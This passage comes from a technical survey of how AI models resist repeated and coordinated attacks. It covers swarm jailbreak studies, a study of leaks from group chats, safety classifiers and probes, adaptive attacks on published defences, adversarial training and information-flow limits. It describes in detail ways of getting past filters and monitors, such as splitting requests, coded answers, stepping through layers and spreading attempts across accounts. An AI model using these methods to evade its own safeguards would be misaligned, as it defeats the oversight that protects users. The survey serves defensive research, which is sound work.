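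The results for Gemini 4 Argon as a target show that many tries achieve little without skill. In this comparison, each of the three Flash models made 150 tries at each of the 100 scenarios, 45,000 in total, and none succeeded. In a separate run with Gemini 3.8 Flash, resistance was 99.1%. Gemini 4 Argon, attacking a copy of itself, broke 13 scenarios with 150 tries at each and 34 with the full allowance.

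Kurakin and colleagues switched off the Gemini models' safety classifiers and external defences against injection, so the figures apply to the models alone, not to Google's products. The attackers also received a graded score for every try, and each try started afresh. Someone who plants text on a web page has neither advantage unless they can practise on their own copy of the target agent, which may only require an account.

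In one experiment, the attackers could also read the target's reasoning before it acted. With Gemini 3.8 Flash as the attacker, this lowered resistance after 150 tries from 73% to 61% when the target was also Gemini 3.8 Flash, and from 100% to 92% when the target was Gemini 4 Argon. Hiding the reasoning therefore helps, but less than choosing a more resistant target model.

Hacking tasks also require skill. In a second experiment, Riegler and colleagues used seven agents running a 1.2-billion-parameter model to search a small program with nine planted flaws. Combined with conventional scanning tools and hand-written test inputs, the agents found all nine. On their own, they pointed to two of the faulty lines and triggered no crashes. Riegler and colleagues suggest that many weak models can supply the variety and persistence that help in finding jailbreaks, while finding such flaws takes several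 steps of reasoning that each model must do itself.

### Notes that outlast one attempt

The DeepMind results don't show how much teamwork contributed, because no experiment removes the notes and rankings or gives a single agent all 320 tries. Kurakin and colleagues report that agents running Gemini 4 Argon, the best attacker, consulted the ranking more often than weaker models and gathered sooner around promising ideas, but Argon might have done nearly as well alone. The swarm broke six of 80 scenarios and an older automated attack broke two, but the two methods differ in much more than teamwork.

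The figures do contain a sign of learning, whoever did the learning. With Gemini 4 Argon as the target, 87% of scenarios survived 150 tries. If each scenario's chance of falling stayed the same from one try to the next, at least 0.87^(320/150), or about 74%, should have survived 320. The share should be higher still if some scenarios are harder than others, for the same reason that the curves in the previous section flattened. The actual share was 66%. The same calculation gives minimums of about 8% for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 10% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, and the actual shares were 6% and 10%. With 100 scenarios, chance could account for any one of these results, but the fact that all three are at or below the minimum suggests that later tries were better than earlier ones.

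The clearest effect came from memory carried over from one scenario to the next. Kurakin and colleagues gave the attacking teams a list of strategies and varied how they filled it. When the list stayed empty, the target, Gemini 3.8 Flash, resisted 91% of scenarios against attacks by the same model and 35% against attacks by Gemini 4 Argon. When the list started empty but grew with every success, resistance fell to 61% and 5%, so both attackers gained 30 percentage points from remembering what had worked on this target. A ready-made list, drawn from attacks on an older Gemini model, helped the weaker attacker by 18 points and the stronger one by only one. This is evidence that keeping records helps, but a single attacker can keep them just as well as a swarm.

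*When LLMs Team Up* (Qi, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) appears to make a much stronger case for teamwork. The researchers gave 25 tasks from a 2021 hacking contest to a team of agents with separate roles. One gathered evidence, others planned and carried out the attack, and another checked the results. With GPT-5 in every role, the team's success rate was 28 to 40 percentage points higher than a lone agent's, depending on the type of task.

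The comparison wasn't quite fair to the lone agent. Each attempt was limited to an hour, and a human operator had to run the lone agent's commands and report the results, while the team ran its own. The team also kept a store of checked findings from one run of a task to the next, and much of its advantage appeared only after the store had built up. On the first of five runs, before the store could help, the team solved almost none of the tasks that involved working out how a program operates and about 40% of those involving websites. The lone agent averaged 0% and 28% respectively. By the fifth run, the team was solving about 80% of both types.

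### One attacker or four on the same budget

In *SwarmLeak*, Farajidizaji, Raina and colleagues (2026) made the comparison that the DeepMind study lacks. They wrote 24 fictional group chats set in healthcare, law, finance and software companies. In each, a victim agent can look up a confidential record but has instructions never to post any of five protected fields, such as a name or a date of birth. The attackers pose as colleagues and try to persuade it to post them.

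Half of the runs used a single attacker, and the rest used four attackers who shared a private channel, with an overseer choosing who spoke next. Both arrangements had a budget of 200,000 tokens, and the four attackers' private discussion counted toward it. GLM 5.2 played every attacker and the overseer. Each victim faced 168 runs of each kind, covering seven styles of persuasion in each of the 24 chats.

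| Victim | Runs with a leak, one attacker | Runs with a leak, four attackers | Protected fields leaked per run, one attacker | Protected fields leaked per run, four attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 99.4% | 98.2% | 85.4% | 68.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 98.8% | 95.2% | 91.9% | 74.2% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 58.9% | 44.6% | 37.7% | 24.6% |
| GLM 5.2 | 0.6% | 0% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

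The swarm did no better than a lone attacker against any victim, and changing the victim affected the results far more than adding attackers did. But four of the five victims leaked almost always or almost never, so their leak rates could show little difference between a swarm and a lone attacker. The evidence from leak rates therefore comes mostly from GPT-OSS 120B, where the lone attacker's rate was 14.3 percentage points higher, a larger gap than chance alone would usually produce with 168 runs each. The two victims that leaked most often add some support, because their first leak gave a lone attacker more of the record than it gave a swarm.

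The token budget may explain much of the swarm's poor performance. An agent rereads the conversation each time it writes a message, and those tokens count toward the budget, so four attackers and an overseer probably had fewer left for requests to the victim. GPT-OSS 120B looked up its confidential record in 95% of the runs with one attacker and 79% of those with four, as one would expect if fewer requests reached it.

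Farajidizaji and colleagues tested only one swarm design. All four attackers used the same style of persuasion, none could reason before speaking, and none was allowed to invent an emergency. The experiment also can't separate the effect of having four apparent colleagues from that of the private channel. Farajidizaji and colleagues cite a Microsoft case study in which one attacker obtained private information by using three identities to back up each other's story, so false corroboration may work in other settings.

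Qi and colleagues ran a similar test on a small scale. In each of ten rounds, agents tried to get three secrets out of a simulated executive. The team obtained 14 secrets in total and the lone agent seven, but the executive recognised the team as hostile in six rounds and the lone agent in only two. Qi and colleagues describe the team as running a lower risk of detection, but their round-by-round results show the opposite. The team might therefore have been easier to defend against for a provider that closes accounts on detection.

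### Whether coordination beats numbers

The results of SwarmLeak and the DeepMind study are compatible because the two studies varied different things. Kurakin and colleagues changed the attacking model but kept the swarm the same, while Farajidizaji and colleagues changed the number of attackers but kept the model the same. Both found very large differences between targets.

The two studies also limited different resources. The DeepMind swarm had a fixed number of tries at the target, but reading notes and thinking between tries did not count against that limit. A failed try was erased before the next one began. In SwarmLeak, all discussion counted against the budget, and a clumsy request stayed in the chat, where the victim could read it. Sharing notes should help much more under the DeepMind rules.

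Real attackers may be limited mainly by queries or by tokens. When rate limits and bans make queries scarce, it is worth using extra tokens to make the most of each query and share the result. If queries are plentiful and tokens are the main expense, adding a few attackers that work alone may be a better use of money than having the existing ones communicate. A provider that tightens query limits should therefore expect the remaining attackers to coordinate more.

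In theory, coordination gives a group no power that one attacker couldn't have. *Reflections and Fragments* (2026) proves that attackers who share a goal and a history, and can coordinate their actions, are equivalent to one attacker who sends a bundle of requests at each turn. The proof assumes that the defender has the same information in both cases. In practice, a monitor that checks each account separately gets less information when the bundle is spread across many accounts. This may be a better reason to form a swarm than any gain in ingenuity.

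Adding attackers without coordinating them can even hinder an attack. *MAStrike* (2026) studies attackers who take over several agents in a system where agents check one another's work. Without coordination, the additional agents often introduced conflicting instructions, which the other agents readily detected. This problem arises when the attackers' messages appear in the same place, as they also do in a group chat. It doesn't affect separate attempts from unrelated accounts.

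The most informative test would compare a coordinated swarm with the same number of attackers working separately, each with a full budget. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) set up both arrangements, as well as a single agent, to attack practice computer networks. They chose the team with a shared channel for their later tests because it could coordinate work across separate parts of a network. Such coordination is useful when one agent's discovery lets another proceed, but many attempts to misuse a model don't have stages that depend on each other in this way.

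None of the studies above makes this comparison for AI deployments, but SwarmLeak's figures suggest that a coordinated swarm would have to beat a high success rate. A lone attacker got a leak from GPT-OSS 120B in 58.9% of runs. Four such attackers, each with its own 200,000 tokens, would get at least one leak about 97% of the time if their attempts were independent, and somewhat less often if some of the chats are much harder than others. Coordination would help the attacker only if a swarm of four with the same 800,000 tokens in total got a leak more often than the four separate attackers would.

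## Defences that judge one request, and limits that need no judgement

Whether or not attackers coordinate, extra attempts help them only if each attempt has some chance of success. A filter that judges each request will misjudge some, so p stays above zero and the defence is more likely to fail as N grows. A limit takes away an action or a permission. An email assistant that has no means of sending mail won't send any, however many times attackers try. Better judgement brings p closer to zero, while a limit makes p exactly zero for some goals, so the survival curve described earlier levels off.

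### Refusals, classifiers and probes

The model makes the first judgement about whether to refuse a request. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026) explains that developers train a model to refuse either by showing it written examples of good answers or by reinforcement learning, in which it responds to malicious prompts and is rewarded for safe responses. To defend against prompt injection, developers also teach it an instruction hierarchy, in which their instructions outrank the user's and both outrank anything in a web page or a tool's output. This ranking is only learned behaviour, since the model receives everything as one stream of text and no outside mechanism enforces the order.

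Many providers therefore add classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes Anthropic's first two, which checked the user's input and the model's output. Anthropic wrote a "constitution" that defined permitted and forbidden content and used it to generate training examples. The output classifier checked each answer as the model wrote it, so it could stop an answer partway through. The system increased computing costs by 23% and refused 0.38% of ordinary traffic, which made it hard to deploy widely.

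*Constitutional Classifiers++*, by Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), describes the successor to that system and reports two weaknesses in the original design. Attackers could scatter pieces of a forbidden request through harmless material, or have the model answer in coded language that looked innocent to a classifier that saw only the output. These tricks also made the model less capable. On a test of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74% to 32% under one attack and to 49% under another. The gap suggests that attackers could find tricks that reduce the model's capability less.

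The solution was an exchange classifier, which evaluates the answer together with the conversation that led to it. This used 50% more compute than the original pair, so Cunningham and colleagues screened exchanges first with a classifier that needed less compute and sent only the suspicious ones to the exchange classifier. In the final version, a probe does the first check.

A probe is a very small classifier that uses the guarded model's activations, the long list of numbers the model produces internally as it processes each token. A linear probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds the results to get a score for harmfulness. Because the model has already computed the activations, the probe adds very little computation. For one open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues put the addition at about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8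 billion for a small separate classifier.

Paid testers looked for jailbreaks in each version. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it drew sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight questions about weapons of mass destruction. An answer was sufficiently detailed if it scored at least half as high as one from an unguarded model.

| System | Red-team queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Compute, original pair = 100 | Production queries refused |
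|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original input and output pair | 695,000 | 13 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The fall in cost is the clearest result. If the original pair added 23% to the cost of running the model, as the 2025 version did, the final system would add less than 1%. With a million queries a day, a refusal rate of 0.05% still means 500 refusals. If one query in 10,000 is an attack, at least 400 of those refusals would be of harmless queries.

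The gain in robustness is less certain. Red-teamers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system, and none found an attack that worked on all eight questions. But if the final system were no more robust than the original pair, the test's 198,000 queries would be expected to produce about 3.7 vulnerabilities, with about a 12% chance of producing one or none. The test was also small by the standards of automated attacks, since Boundary Point Jailbreaking, described in the previous section, used more than three times as many queries against Anthropic's classifiers. Experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the version with two classifiers in sequence, though they needed considerable effort and automated tools.

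Google has also put probes into production to detect requests to Gemini for help with cyberattacks. These requests are hard to filter because they closely resemble legitimate security work. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) set their thresholds by treating a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack. The probe they selected marked 0.7% of harmless coding prompts and 6.7% of harmless security questions as attacks.

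The probe missed 8.6% of plainly worded attacks, the same share as Gemini 2.5 Flash, which cost more than 10,000 times as much to use as a classifier. When another model had rewritten the attacks as stories, the probe missed 42% of them and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21%. An attacker who tried five such rewritings would get at least one past the probe about 94% of the time if the attempts were independent. Sending only the probe's uncertain cases, about 8% of the total, to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave fewer weighted errors than using either alone, although the margins of error were wide.

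Long inputs caused a separate problem. A simple probe averages its scores over the whole input, so a short malicious request barely changes the average when it is surrounded by hundreds of thousands of tokens of harmless code. Such a probe missed 99% of the attacks in very long prompts. The selected probe instead uses the highest average over any ten consecutive tokens, and it missed only 3%. Kramár and colleagues designed the probe to fix this weakness, but they acknowledge that their methods don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt.

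### What fixed tests miss

Developers often test a defence by replaying a list of known attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) re-examined 12 published defences, most with originally reported attack success rates near zero. They adapted the attack to each defence, usually with an automated loop that generated attempts, scored the responses and used the best attempts to produce the next batch. Against most of the defences, these attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time.

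Two of the defences relied on careful prompting. Spotlighting marks untrusted material to help the model tell it apart from its instructions, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after that material. Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against them, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against MetaSecAlign, which trains the model to resist injected instructions, the success rate rose from 2% for fixed attacks to 96% for adaptive ones. Three of four separate filters let through more than 90% of adaptive attacks, and the fourth let through 71%.

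Another defence, MELON, depends partly on secrecy. It runs the agent a second time with a hidden dummy task in place of the user's request. If the agent makes the same tool calls again, those calls probably came from instructions in the material it read. Even attackers who knew nothing about this check succeeded 76% of the time, and those who knew how it worked succeeded 95% of the time.

Nasr and colleagues tested whether a defence could be broken at all, so they gave the attackers ample computing power. Against the filters, the attackers also saw a confidence score, which a deployed filter need not reveal. The success rates were therefore measured after a long search, so they can't be used as p and don't show that any filter will fail after a few tries. A filter that an optimiser eventually defeats may still stop most casual misuse, which is why Nasr and colleagues consider filters worth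 having.

A low success rate against a fixed list of attacks is very weak evidence of robustness. The developers may have trained on similar attacks, and a real attacker will try something else when an attack fails. A useful test needs an attacker who knows the design, adapts to failures and has a stated budget. It should report the attacker's success rate at several points along that budget. It should also include human attackers. In a selected set of scenarios, automated search succeeded in 69%, while the more than 500 entrants in a contest collectively succeeded in all of them.

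Such a test also goes out of date. The DeepMind swarm experiments showed that switching to a stronger attacking model can sharply lower a target's measured resistance, even though the target hasn't changed.

### Training against an automated attacker

Could developers use adaptive attacks to train a better defence? Nasr and colleagues found that training on a fixed set of attacks failed, but they point to a more encouraging precedent from image recognition. Training did help there when researchers kept optimising new attacks against the model as it learned, though only for the kinds of attack they used. OpenAI has since applied this idea to language models on a large scale with GPT-Red, an attacking model. (Milad Nasr worked on both projects.)

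In each round of training, the software selects a task and a place where outside text enters the task, such as a web page or email. GPT-Red receives a malicious goal, tries out drafts on a defending model and submits a final attack. The defender then carries out the task with the attack in place. GPT-Red earns a reward if a valid attack achieves its goal, and the defender earns one for resisting while completing the user's task. Both models then update. With only one defender, GPT-Red tended to settle on a narrow set of tricks, so Wallace and colleagues trained it against many.

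OpenAI used about as much computing power for this as for the reinforcement learning of a recent production model, then added GPT-Red's attacks to the training of GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9% of a difficult class of attacks that imitate the target's own reasoning, while the older GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2%. GPT-5.6 also resisted every valid attack in a set that people had written for a 2025 competition. Fewer than 4% of GPT-Red's attacks on it succeeded in scenarios from the same competition that OpenAI had kept out of training.

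That last test is the most relevant to an attacker who keeps trying, since GPT-Red could practise on GPT-5.6 before submitting each attack. If the 4% success rate applied equally to every scenario and the attempts were independent, an attacker would have an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts. The real figure is probably lower because some scenarios are harder than others. The test also left out the other protections in OpenAI's products.

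The training's effect on unfamiliar attacks is harder to predict. On especially strong attacks and types of task that OpenAI had held back, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks, depending on the test set. GPT-Red also generated many of the test attacks, so an attacker with a different style might succeed more often. Wallace and colleagues say GPT-Red has had less training on images, long conversations and requests for forbidden content. The method makes familiar attacks much less likely to succeed, but the model still judges each request. Kurakin and colleagues concluded from their swarm experiments that defenders should probably not rely on hardening the model alone.

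### Limiting what an agent can do

Microsoft's rule of thumb for agent designers is that an attacker can use prompt injection to make an agent do anything it can do for its user. This supports least privilege, the security principle of granting only the permissions a task requires. An assistant that summarises mail needs permission to read messages but not to send or delete them. Removing the send and delete permissions stops every injection that depends on them, however well the attacker words it.

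People often want the assistant to send mail, but *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that a general permission to do so also covers messages an attacker asks for. A more precise limit has to account for where information came from and where it's going.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who asks an assistant to summarise recent emails about Project X and send the summary to their manager. One of the emails contains a hidden instruction to send the top message in the mailbox to an outside address. An ordinary agent reads the request and the emails together, so its safety depends on the model ignoring the instruction.

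One answer is to use two models, an idea that Willison (2023) proposed in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. A privileged model can use tools but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads that text but has no tools. CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind that Willison (2025) describes in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, adds checks on the information that passes between them. It would handle the poisoned email like this:

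1. The privileged model sees only the user's request. It writes a short program that fetches the emails, has the quarantined model summarise them, looks up the manager's address and sends the summary there.
2. Ordinary software runs the program and stores the emails in a variable. The privileged model never reads them.
3. The quarantined model reads the emails, including the poisoned one. Even if it obeys the hidden instruction, it can only return a bad summary.
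4. Before sending anything, the software checks where the recipient's address came from. It came from the user's own contacts, so the policy allows the message.

The program contains no step that sends mail to the attacker, and nothing in the emails can add one. The last check matters when the plan depends on untrusted text. Suppose the user asks the assistant to find Bob's address in an email and write to him. An injected instruction could make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead, and the original two-model design would use it. CaMeL records that the address came from an untrusted email, so it can block the message or ask the user.

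FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, gives each piece of data two labels, one for whether it is trusted and one for who may read it. The labels carry over when data is combined, so anything made partly from untrusted text is untrusted, and a summary of two documents may go only to people allowed to read both.

FIDES's planner, the model that chooses the next action, can respond to results as they arrive, whereas CaMeL has to write the whole plan in advance. If the planner read the poisoned email directly, everything it did afterwards would count as untrusted, and the policy would stop it from sending mail to an outside address. FIDES therefore hides the email in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. A quarantined model can inspect the contents and return an answer in a fixed format, such as a date, which leaves little room for hidden instructions.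 *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) treats both systems as implementations of Willison's two-model idea.

### What these limits cost and leave open

With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo, a public test of prompt injection. Some attacks succeeded without the policy checks, so separating the models was not enough. AgentDojo's attacks are fixed, so it would be a poor test of a filter, but this matters less for FIDES because its decisions depend on where data came from and don't change when an attack is reworded. The main risks are a bad policy, a wrong label or a fault in the software. Microsoft has since added FIDES to its tools for building agents, according to *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026).

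*CapLite* (2026) reports a slightly weaker result for CaMeL. In its tests on small models, 20 of 13,935 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, or about 0.14%. The paper promotes a rival defence, but even its result shows CaMeL stopping nearly every attack. Three more permissive defences let through between 214 and 676 attacks.

However, agents with the permissive defences finished 35% to 41% of their tasks while under attack, compared with about 29% for agents with CaMeL or CapLite. CaMeL also used 93,700 tokens per task, more than three times as many as an undefended agent.

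The tasks most at risk are those in which untrusted text has to determine what happens next. Costa and colleagues mention a user who asks an agent to complete everything due today in a to-do app. The agent can't plan this without reading the list, and the limits are meant to control how it acts on what it reads. FIDES can recover some of these tasks through its fixed-format answers. Under the same strict policies, it completed 8% more tasks than a basic planner with GPT-4o and 16% more with OpenAI's o1. When the policies were switched off, its extra machinery led it to complete 6.3% fewer tasks than the basic planner.

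A more practical difficulty is that CaMeL writes its program before any tool returns results, so it needs a description of each tool's output format in advance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) found that adding this information was necessary for reasonable performance, but describes the work as modest and needed only once for each set of tools. Writing and maintaining the policies is probably more work. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes researchers who openly accept the trade-off and propose designs that deliberately prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks.

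Even a correct policy leaves some attacks open. In the Project X example, the poisoned email could still distort the summary, and the manager might act on false information. These systems also don't stop jailbreaks, because they trust the user's request, and in a jailbreak the user is the attacker. A company can limit a user's access to tools and data, but if it offers a model that answers questions freely, it still has to judge which answers are dangerous. The same problem applies to distillation, where every answer may be harmless.

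### When people have to approve an action

Human confirmation covers some cases that a policy can't settle. For example, CaMeL can require confirmation before writing to an unknown address, and many other agents require it before deleting files or spending money. This works best for rare actions that the user can't undo, provided the confirmation request shows exactly what will happen and where the information came from.

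Confirmation still relies on the user's judgement, and it becomes less effective as requests increase. If a user wrongly approves 2% of malicious requests, an attacker who can trigger 50 independent requests has a 64% chance of getting at least one approved. The error rate is also likely to rise as requests accumulate. Willison warns that people who face constant requests may start approving everything, and Costa and colleagues note that attackers can also deceive the approver. An attacker who plants instructions on thousands of web pages can trigger many of these requests at almost no cost.

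The best remedy is to ask the user for confirmation less often, by letting the agent take reversible actions freely and forbidding actions it never needs. A designer could also cap the number of questions and refuse further requests after that. This would turn confirmation back into a limit, but an attacker could use up the allowance and block the user's legitimate work.

| Defence | Does it wear down with attempts? | Cost to ordinary users |
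|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Yes | Some harmless requests refused |
| Training against an automated attacker | Yes, but more slowly for attacks like those in training | Possible extra refusals; the developer pays for a large training run |
| Original Constitutional Classifiers | Yes | 0.38% of queries refused; 23% more computing |
| Constitutional Classifiers++ | Yes | 0.05% of queries refused; little extra computing |
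| Gemini probe used alone | Yes, quickly if attackers reword their requests | 0.7% of harmless coding prompts and 6.7% of harmless security questions marked |
| Least privilege | No, for the actions it removes | Some features unavailable |
| CaMeL and FIDES | No, for actions their policies cover correctly | Some tasks fail; policies need upkeep; CaMeL used over three times as many tokens |
| Human confirmation | Yes, as questions accumulate | Interruptions and delays |

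## How many layers are needed, and when layers fail together

Most of the defences in the table above let some attempts through, so providers stack several of them and hope that one layer will catch what another misses. How many layers would it take to withstand a million cheap attempts? Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, has worked this out for three idealised cases. Lohn (2025), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, writes about hacking in general, and Lohn's revised version (2026) keeps the same equations. They fit any defence in which an attempt has to pass several layers. (His symbol for q is p.)

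### Layers that have to hold

If n layers fail independently, each with chance q, an attempt gets past all of them with chance q^n. Putting this in place of p in the single-layer formula gives the chance L of at least one breach in N independent attempts:

L = 1 − (1 − q^n)^N.

When L is small, it is close to N × q^n, so each added layer lets the defender withstand 1/q times as many attempts at the same risk. Lohn gives the example of very weak layers that each miss 43% of attempts. Ten of these layers keep the risk from five attempts at about 0.1%. About 25 keep it there against a million attempts, so 2.5 times as many layers withstand 200,000 times as many attempts.

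Fewer layers are needed when each has a lower q. For a million attempts, nine layers are enough with q at 10%, and five are enough with q at 1%. A defender limited to ten layers would get the same protection as 25 layers with q at 43% by lowering q to about 13%.

Using one average q for every layer is a cautious simplification because it can overestimate how many attempts get through. For example, if one layer always fails and another never does, their average q is 50%. By the formula, a quarter of attempts would get through both layers, but in fact none would.

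Deciding what counts as a layer is a more serious difficulty. Lohn defines q as the chance that a defence fails or is irrelevant to the attack. A classifier trained on questions about weapons has a q near 1 against a hidden instruction to delete someone's files. A company may therefore run a dozen safeguards but have only two or three layers against any particular attack.

### Layers that buy time

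In Lohn's second model no layer has to hold. Each one only delays the attacker while defenders have a chance to notice. Suppose defenders detect intruders at a steady rate λ and each layer takes an attacker time τ to get through. The attacker then passes one layer unnoticed with chance e^(−λτ) and all n with chance e^(−λτn), which gives

L = 1 − (1 − e^(−λτn))^N.

The product λτ is the time an intruder needs to get through one layer divided by the average time defenders need to detect the intruder. When the two times are equal (λτ = 1), 21 layers keep the risk that any of a million attempts succeeds at about 0.08%.

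Risk depends far more on the relative speed of attackers and defenders than on their absolute speed. If AI doubles the speed of both sides, λτ stays the same, but attackers can make twice as many attempts, so the risk rises to 0.15%. One more layer more than makes up for that. If only the attackers become twice as fast, λτ falls to 0.5, more than 25 of the million attempts succeed on average, and the defender needs 42 layers to return to the old risk.

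Lohn is unsure which side AI will speed up more. Some attack steps are hard to speed up because stolen files travel only as fast as the network allows, and a deceptive email doesn't work until someone opens it. Defenders can also slow attacks by requiring approval for risky actions, throttling transfers or locking accounts. In the formula, doubling τ has the same effect as doubling the detection rate.

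This model suits break-ins to the servers around an AI model better than jailbreaks. A filter answers within seconds, which leaves little time to detect an attacker during a single attempt. When attackers query a filter thousands of times, it makes more sense to count attempts than hours.

### Attackers who learn

In Lohn's third model, an attacker works on one layer until an attempt gets past it, and from then on that layer no longer stops them. If each layer misses a fraction q of attempts, the attacker fails an average of (1 − q)/q times per layer, or about n(1 − q)/q times across all n layers. For 15 layers that each miss 5% of attempts, that is 285 failures. An attacker who learned nothing and had to get past all 15 layers at once would need around 3 × 10^19 tries.

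Learning removes nearly all of the protection that comes from multiplying the layers. The defender's remaining advantage is that each failure may give the attacker away. If defenders detect a failed attempt with chance d, the attacker stays hidden throughout with chance

b = (1 − d)^(n(1 − q)/q),

and the chance that at least one of A separate attackers succeeds is L = 1 − (1 − b)^A.

For L to be small, A × b, the average number of attackers who get through, has to be well below 1. Taking logarithms, −ln b − ln A has to be well above zero. When q and d are small, (1 − q)/q is close to 1/q and ln(1 − d) is close to −d, so −ln b is roughly nd/q. Lohn therefore arrives at this condition for a workable defence:

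nd/q − ln A > 1.

The threshold is lenient, since a value of exactly 1 corresponds to a breach risk of about 31%. A risk of 5% requires a value of about 3, and a risk of 0.1% requires about 7.

The worked example has 100,000 attackers and 15 layers, with q and d both at 5%. This makes nd/q 15 and ln A 11.5, a difference of 3.5. The full formula gives a risk of 4.4%. Lohn calculates that doubling the layers, doubling d or halving q would each reduce the risk to about one in a hundred million.

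These figures are too optimistic, because the formula gives every attacker the average number of failures. Real attackers would vary, and those who get through would mostly be the lucky ones who failed far less often than 285 times. The following correction is not in either version of the paper, but it uses the same assumptions. Each attempt at a layer breaks it (chance q), fails and gives the attacker away (chance (1 − q) × d), or fails unnoticed, in which case the attacker tries again. The chance of breaking the layer before detection is therefore

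q / (q + d − qd),

and the chance of getting through all n layers is the nth power of that.

When q and d are both 5%, an attacker has a 51% chance of passing each layer and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of passing all 15. On average, four or five of the 100,000 attackers get through, and the chance that at least one does is about 99%, not 4.4%. Reducing that chance to under 5% takes 22 layers.

The seven extra layers are consistent with Lohn's broader point that a moderate number of layers can offset a huge number of attackers. But the correction changes how much each improvement lowers the risk. Starting from 15 layers, doubling the number of layers lowers the risk to about 0.02%, while doubling d or halving q lowers it only to about 1%.

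Lohn's analysis leaves out two possibilities that could matter even more: attackers might share what they find, and a detected attacker might continue from another account. Lohn assumes they won't share because they would worry that defenders would listen in and repair the flaws. That is plausible for rival criminals, but hardly for a swarm with one operator and a private message board. If attackers pool their findings and lose only the account they were using when detected, the whole swarm needs about 300 attempts to get through 15 layers and loses around 14 accounts on the way.

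The other omission favours the attackers. In the model, a repair made after detecting one attacker doesn't stop the others, although a patch or a new password would often stop everyone who relied on the old flaw. If every detection led to repairs that worked against everyone, the swarm would have to start again each time, with one chance in 22,000 per run. A provider facing a swarm therefore gains much more from a detection if it repairs the layer than if it only closes the account.

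### Hiding which layer refused

Attackers can work through layers one at a time only if they can tell how far an attempt got. *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025), a study from FAR.AI, UK AISI and the University of Oxford, found that attacking safeguards stage by stage can defeat a pipeline that stops ordinary attacks, although the layers still give partial protection.

McKenzie and colleagues mainly advise making every refusal look alike, whichever layer produces it. When a classifier blocks a request, a provider could have the guarded model write the refusal. Response times can also reveal which layer refused, so they suggest running a request through the remaining stages even after an early one has flagged it. The extra computing should be modest, since good filters block few requests.

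In Lohn's terms, hiding which layer blocked an attempt pushes the attacker from 285 failures back towards having to beat all 15 layers at once. It's unlikely to push them all the way, because they can practise on their own similar pipeline. For this reason, McKenzie and colleagues also advise providers to train their safeguard models on private data and not to release those models or closely related ones. Hiding the layer also makes it harder for honest users to learn why they were refused and to rephrase or appeal.

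### When one attempt passes every layer

Everything so far has assumed that the layers fail independently. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show why this matters with an example. Ten independent safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time all fail together once in ten billion cases. If they always fail in the same cases, they all fail together 10% of the time, which is no better than using one technique. Dung and Mai study methods for making AI systems themselves safe, and they tentatively conclude that many of these methods share ways of failing.

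Layers around a deployment probably fall somewhere between these extremes. The following extension of Lohn's first model is an original derivation and not his. Suppose a share c of attempts passes every layer at once, perhaps because no layer checks what those attempts exploit. The remaining attempts meet n independent layers. The chance per attempt is then

p = c + (1 − c) × q^n,

and the risk from N attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Adding layers makes q^n as small as the defender likes, but p never falls below c. The table shows the effect for a million attempts against layers that each miss 43%.

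| Layers | Breach risk, no shared failure | Breach risk, c = one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | practically certain | practically certain |
| 15 | 96% | 98% |
| 20 | 4.6% | 65% |
| 25 | 0.07% | 63% |
| 30 | 0.001% | 63% |

If c is one in a million, adding layers beyond about 20 helps the defender very little. The risk from a million attempts can fall to 0.1% only if c is at most one in a billion.

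No practical test could confirm that, since a tester would need about three billion attempts without a breach. Any calculation that multiplies the layers' failure rates to reach a risk this low relies on an assumption that sampling can't check. c also changes under attack, because an adaptive attacker who finds one attempt that passes every layer will send more like it.

In *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, Singh and Srinivasa (2026) built a small system that shows how such a gap can arise. A guard checked a coding agent's requests, and a sandbox (a closed-off environment for running programs) blocked the agent's network access. The agent still had to send status reports to an approved service, so a separate program delivered any request the guard allowed. When a hidden instruction made the agent include a secret in its report, the program delivered the secret too. The guard had approved the destination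 without checking the contents, and the delivery didn't go through the sandbox.

More layers of the same kind wouldn't have helped. A check on the contents stopped many of these leaks without disrupting the harmless tasks, but some secrets still got past it in altered form. Singh and Srinivasa used one model and tasks they wrote themselves, so their results show that such a gap can exist but are weak evidence of how common it is.

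### How often layers fail together in practice

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states that everyone recommends layers "and nobody says what a layer is worth". Two studies from 2026 try to measure the value of a layer.

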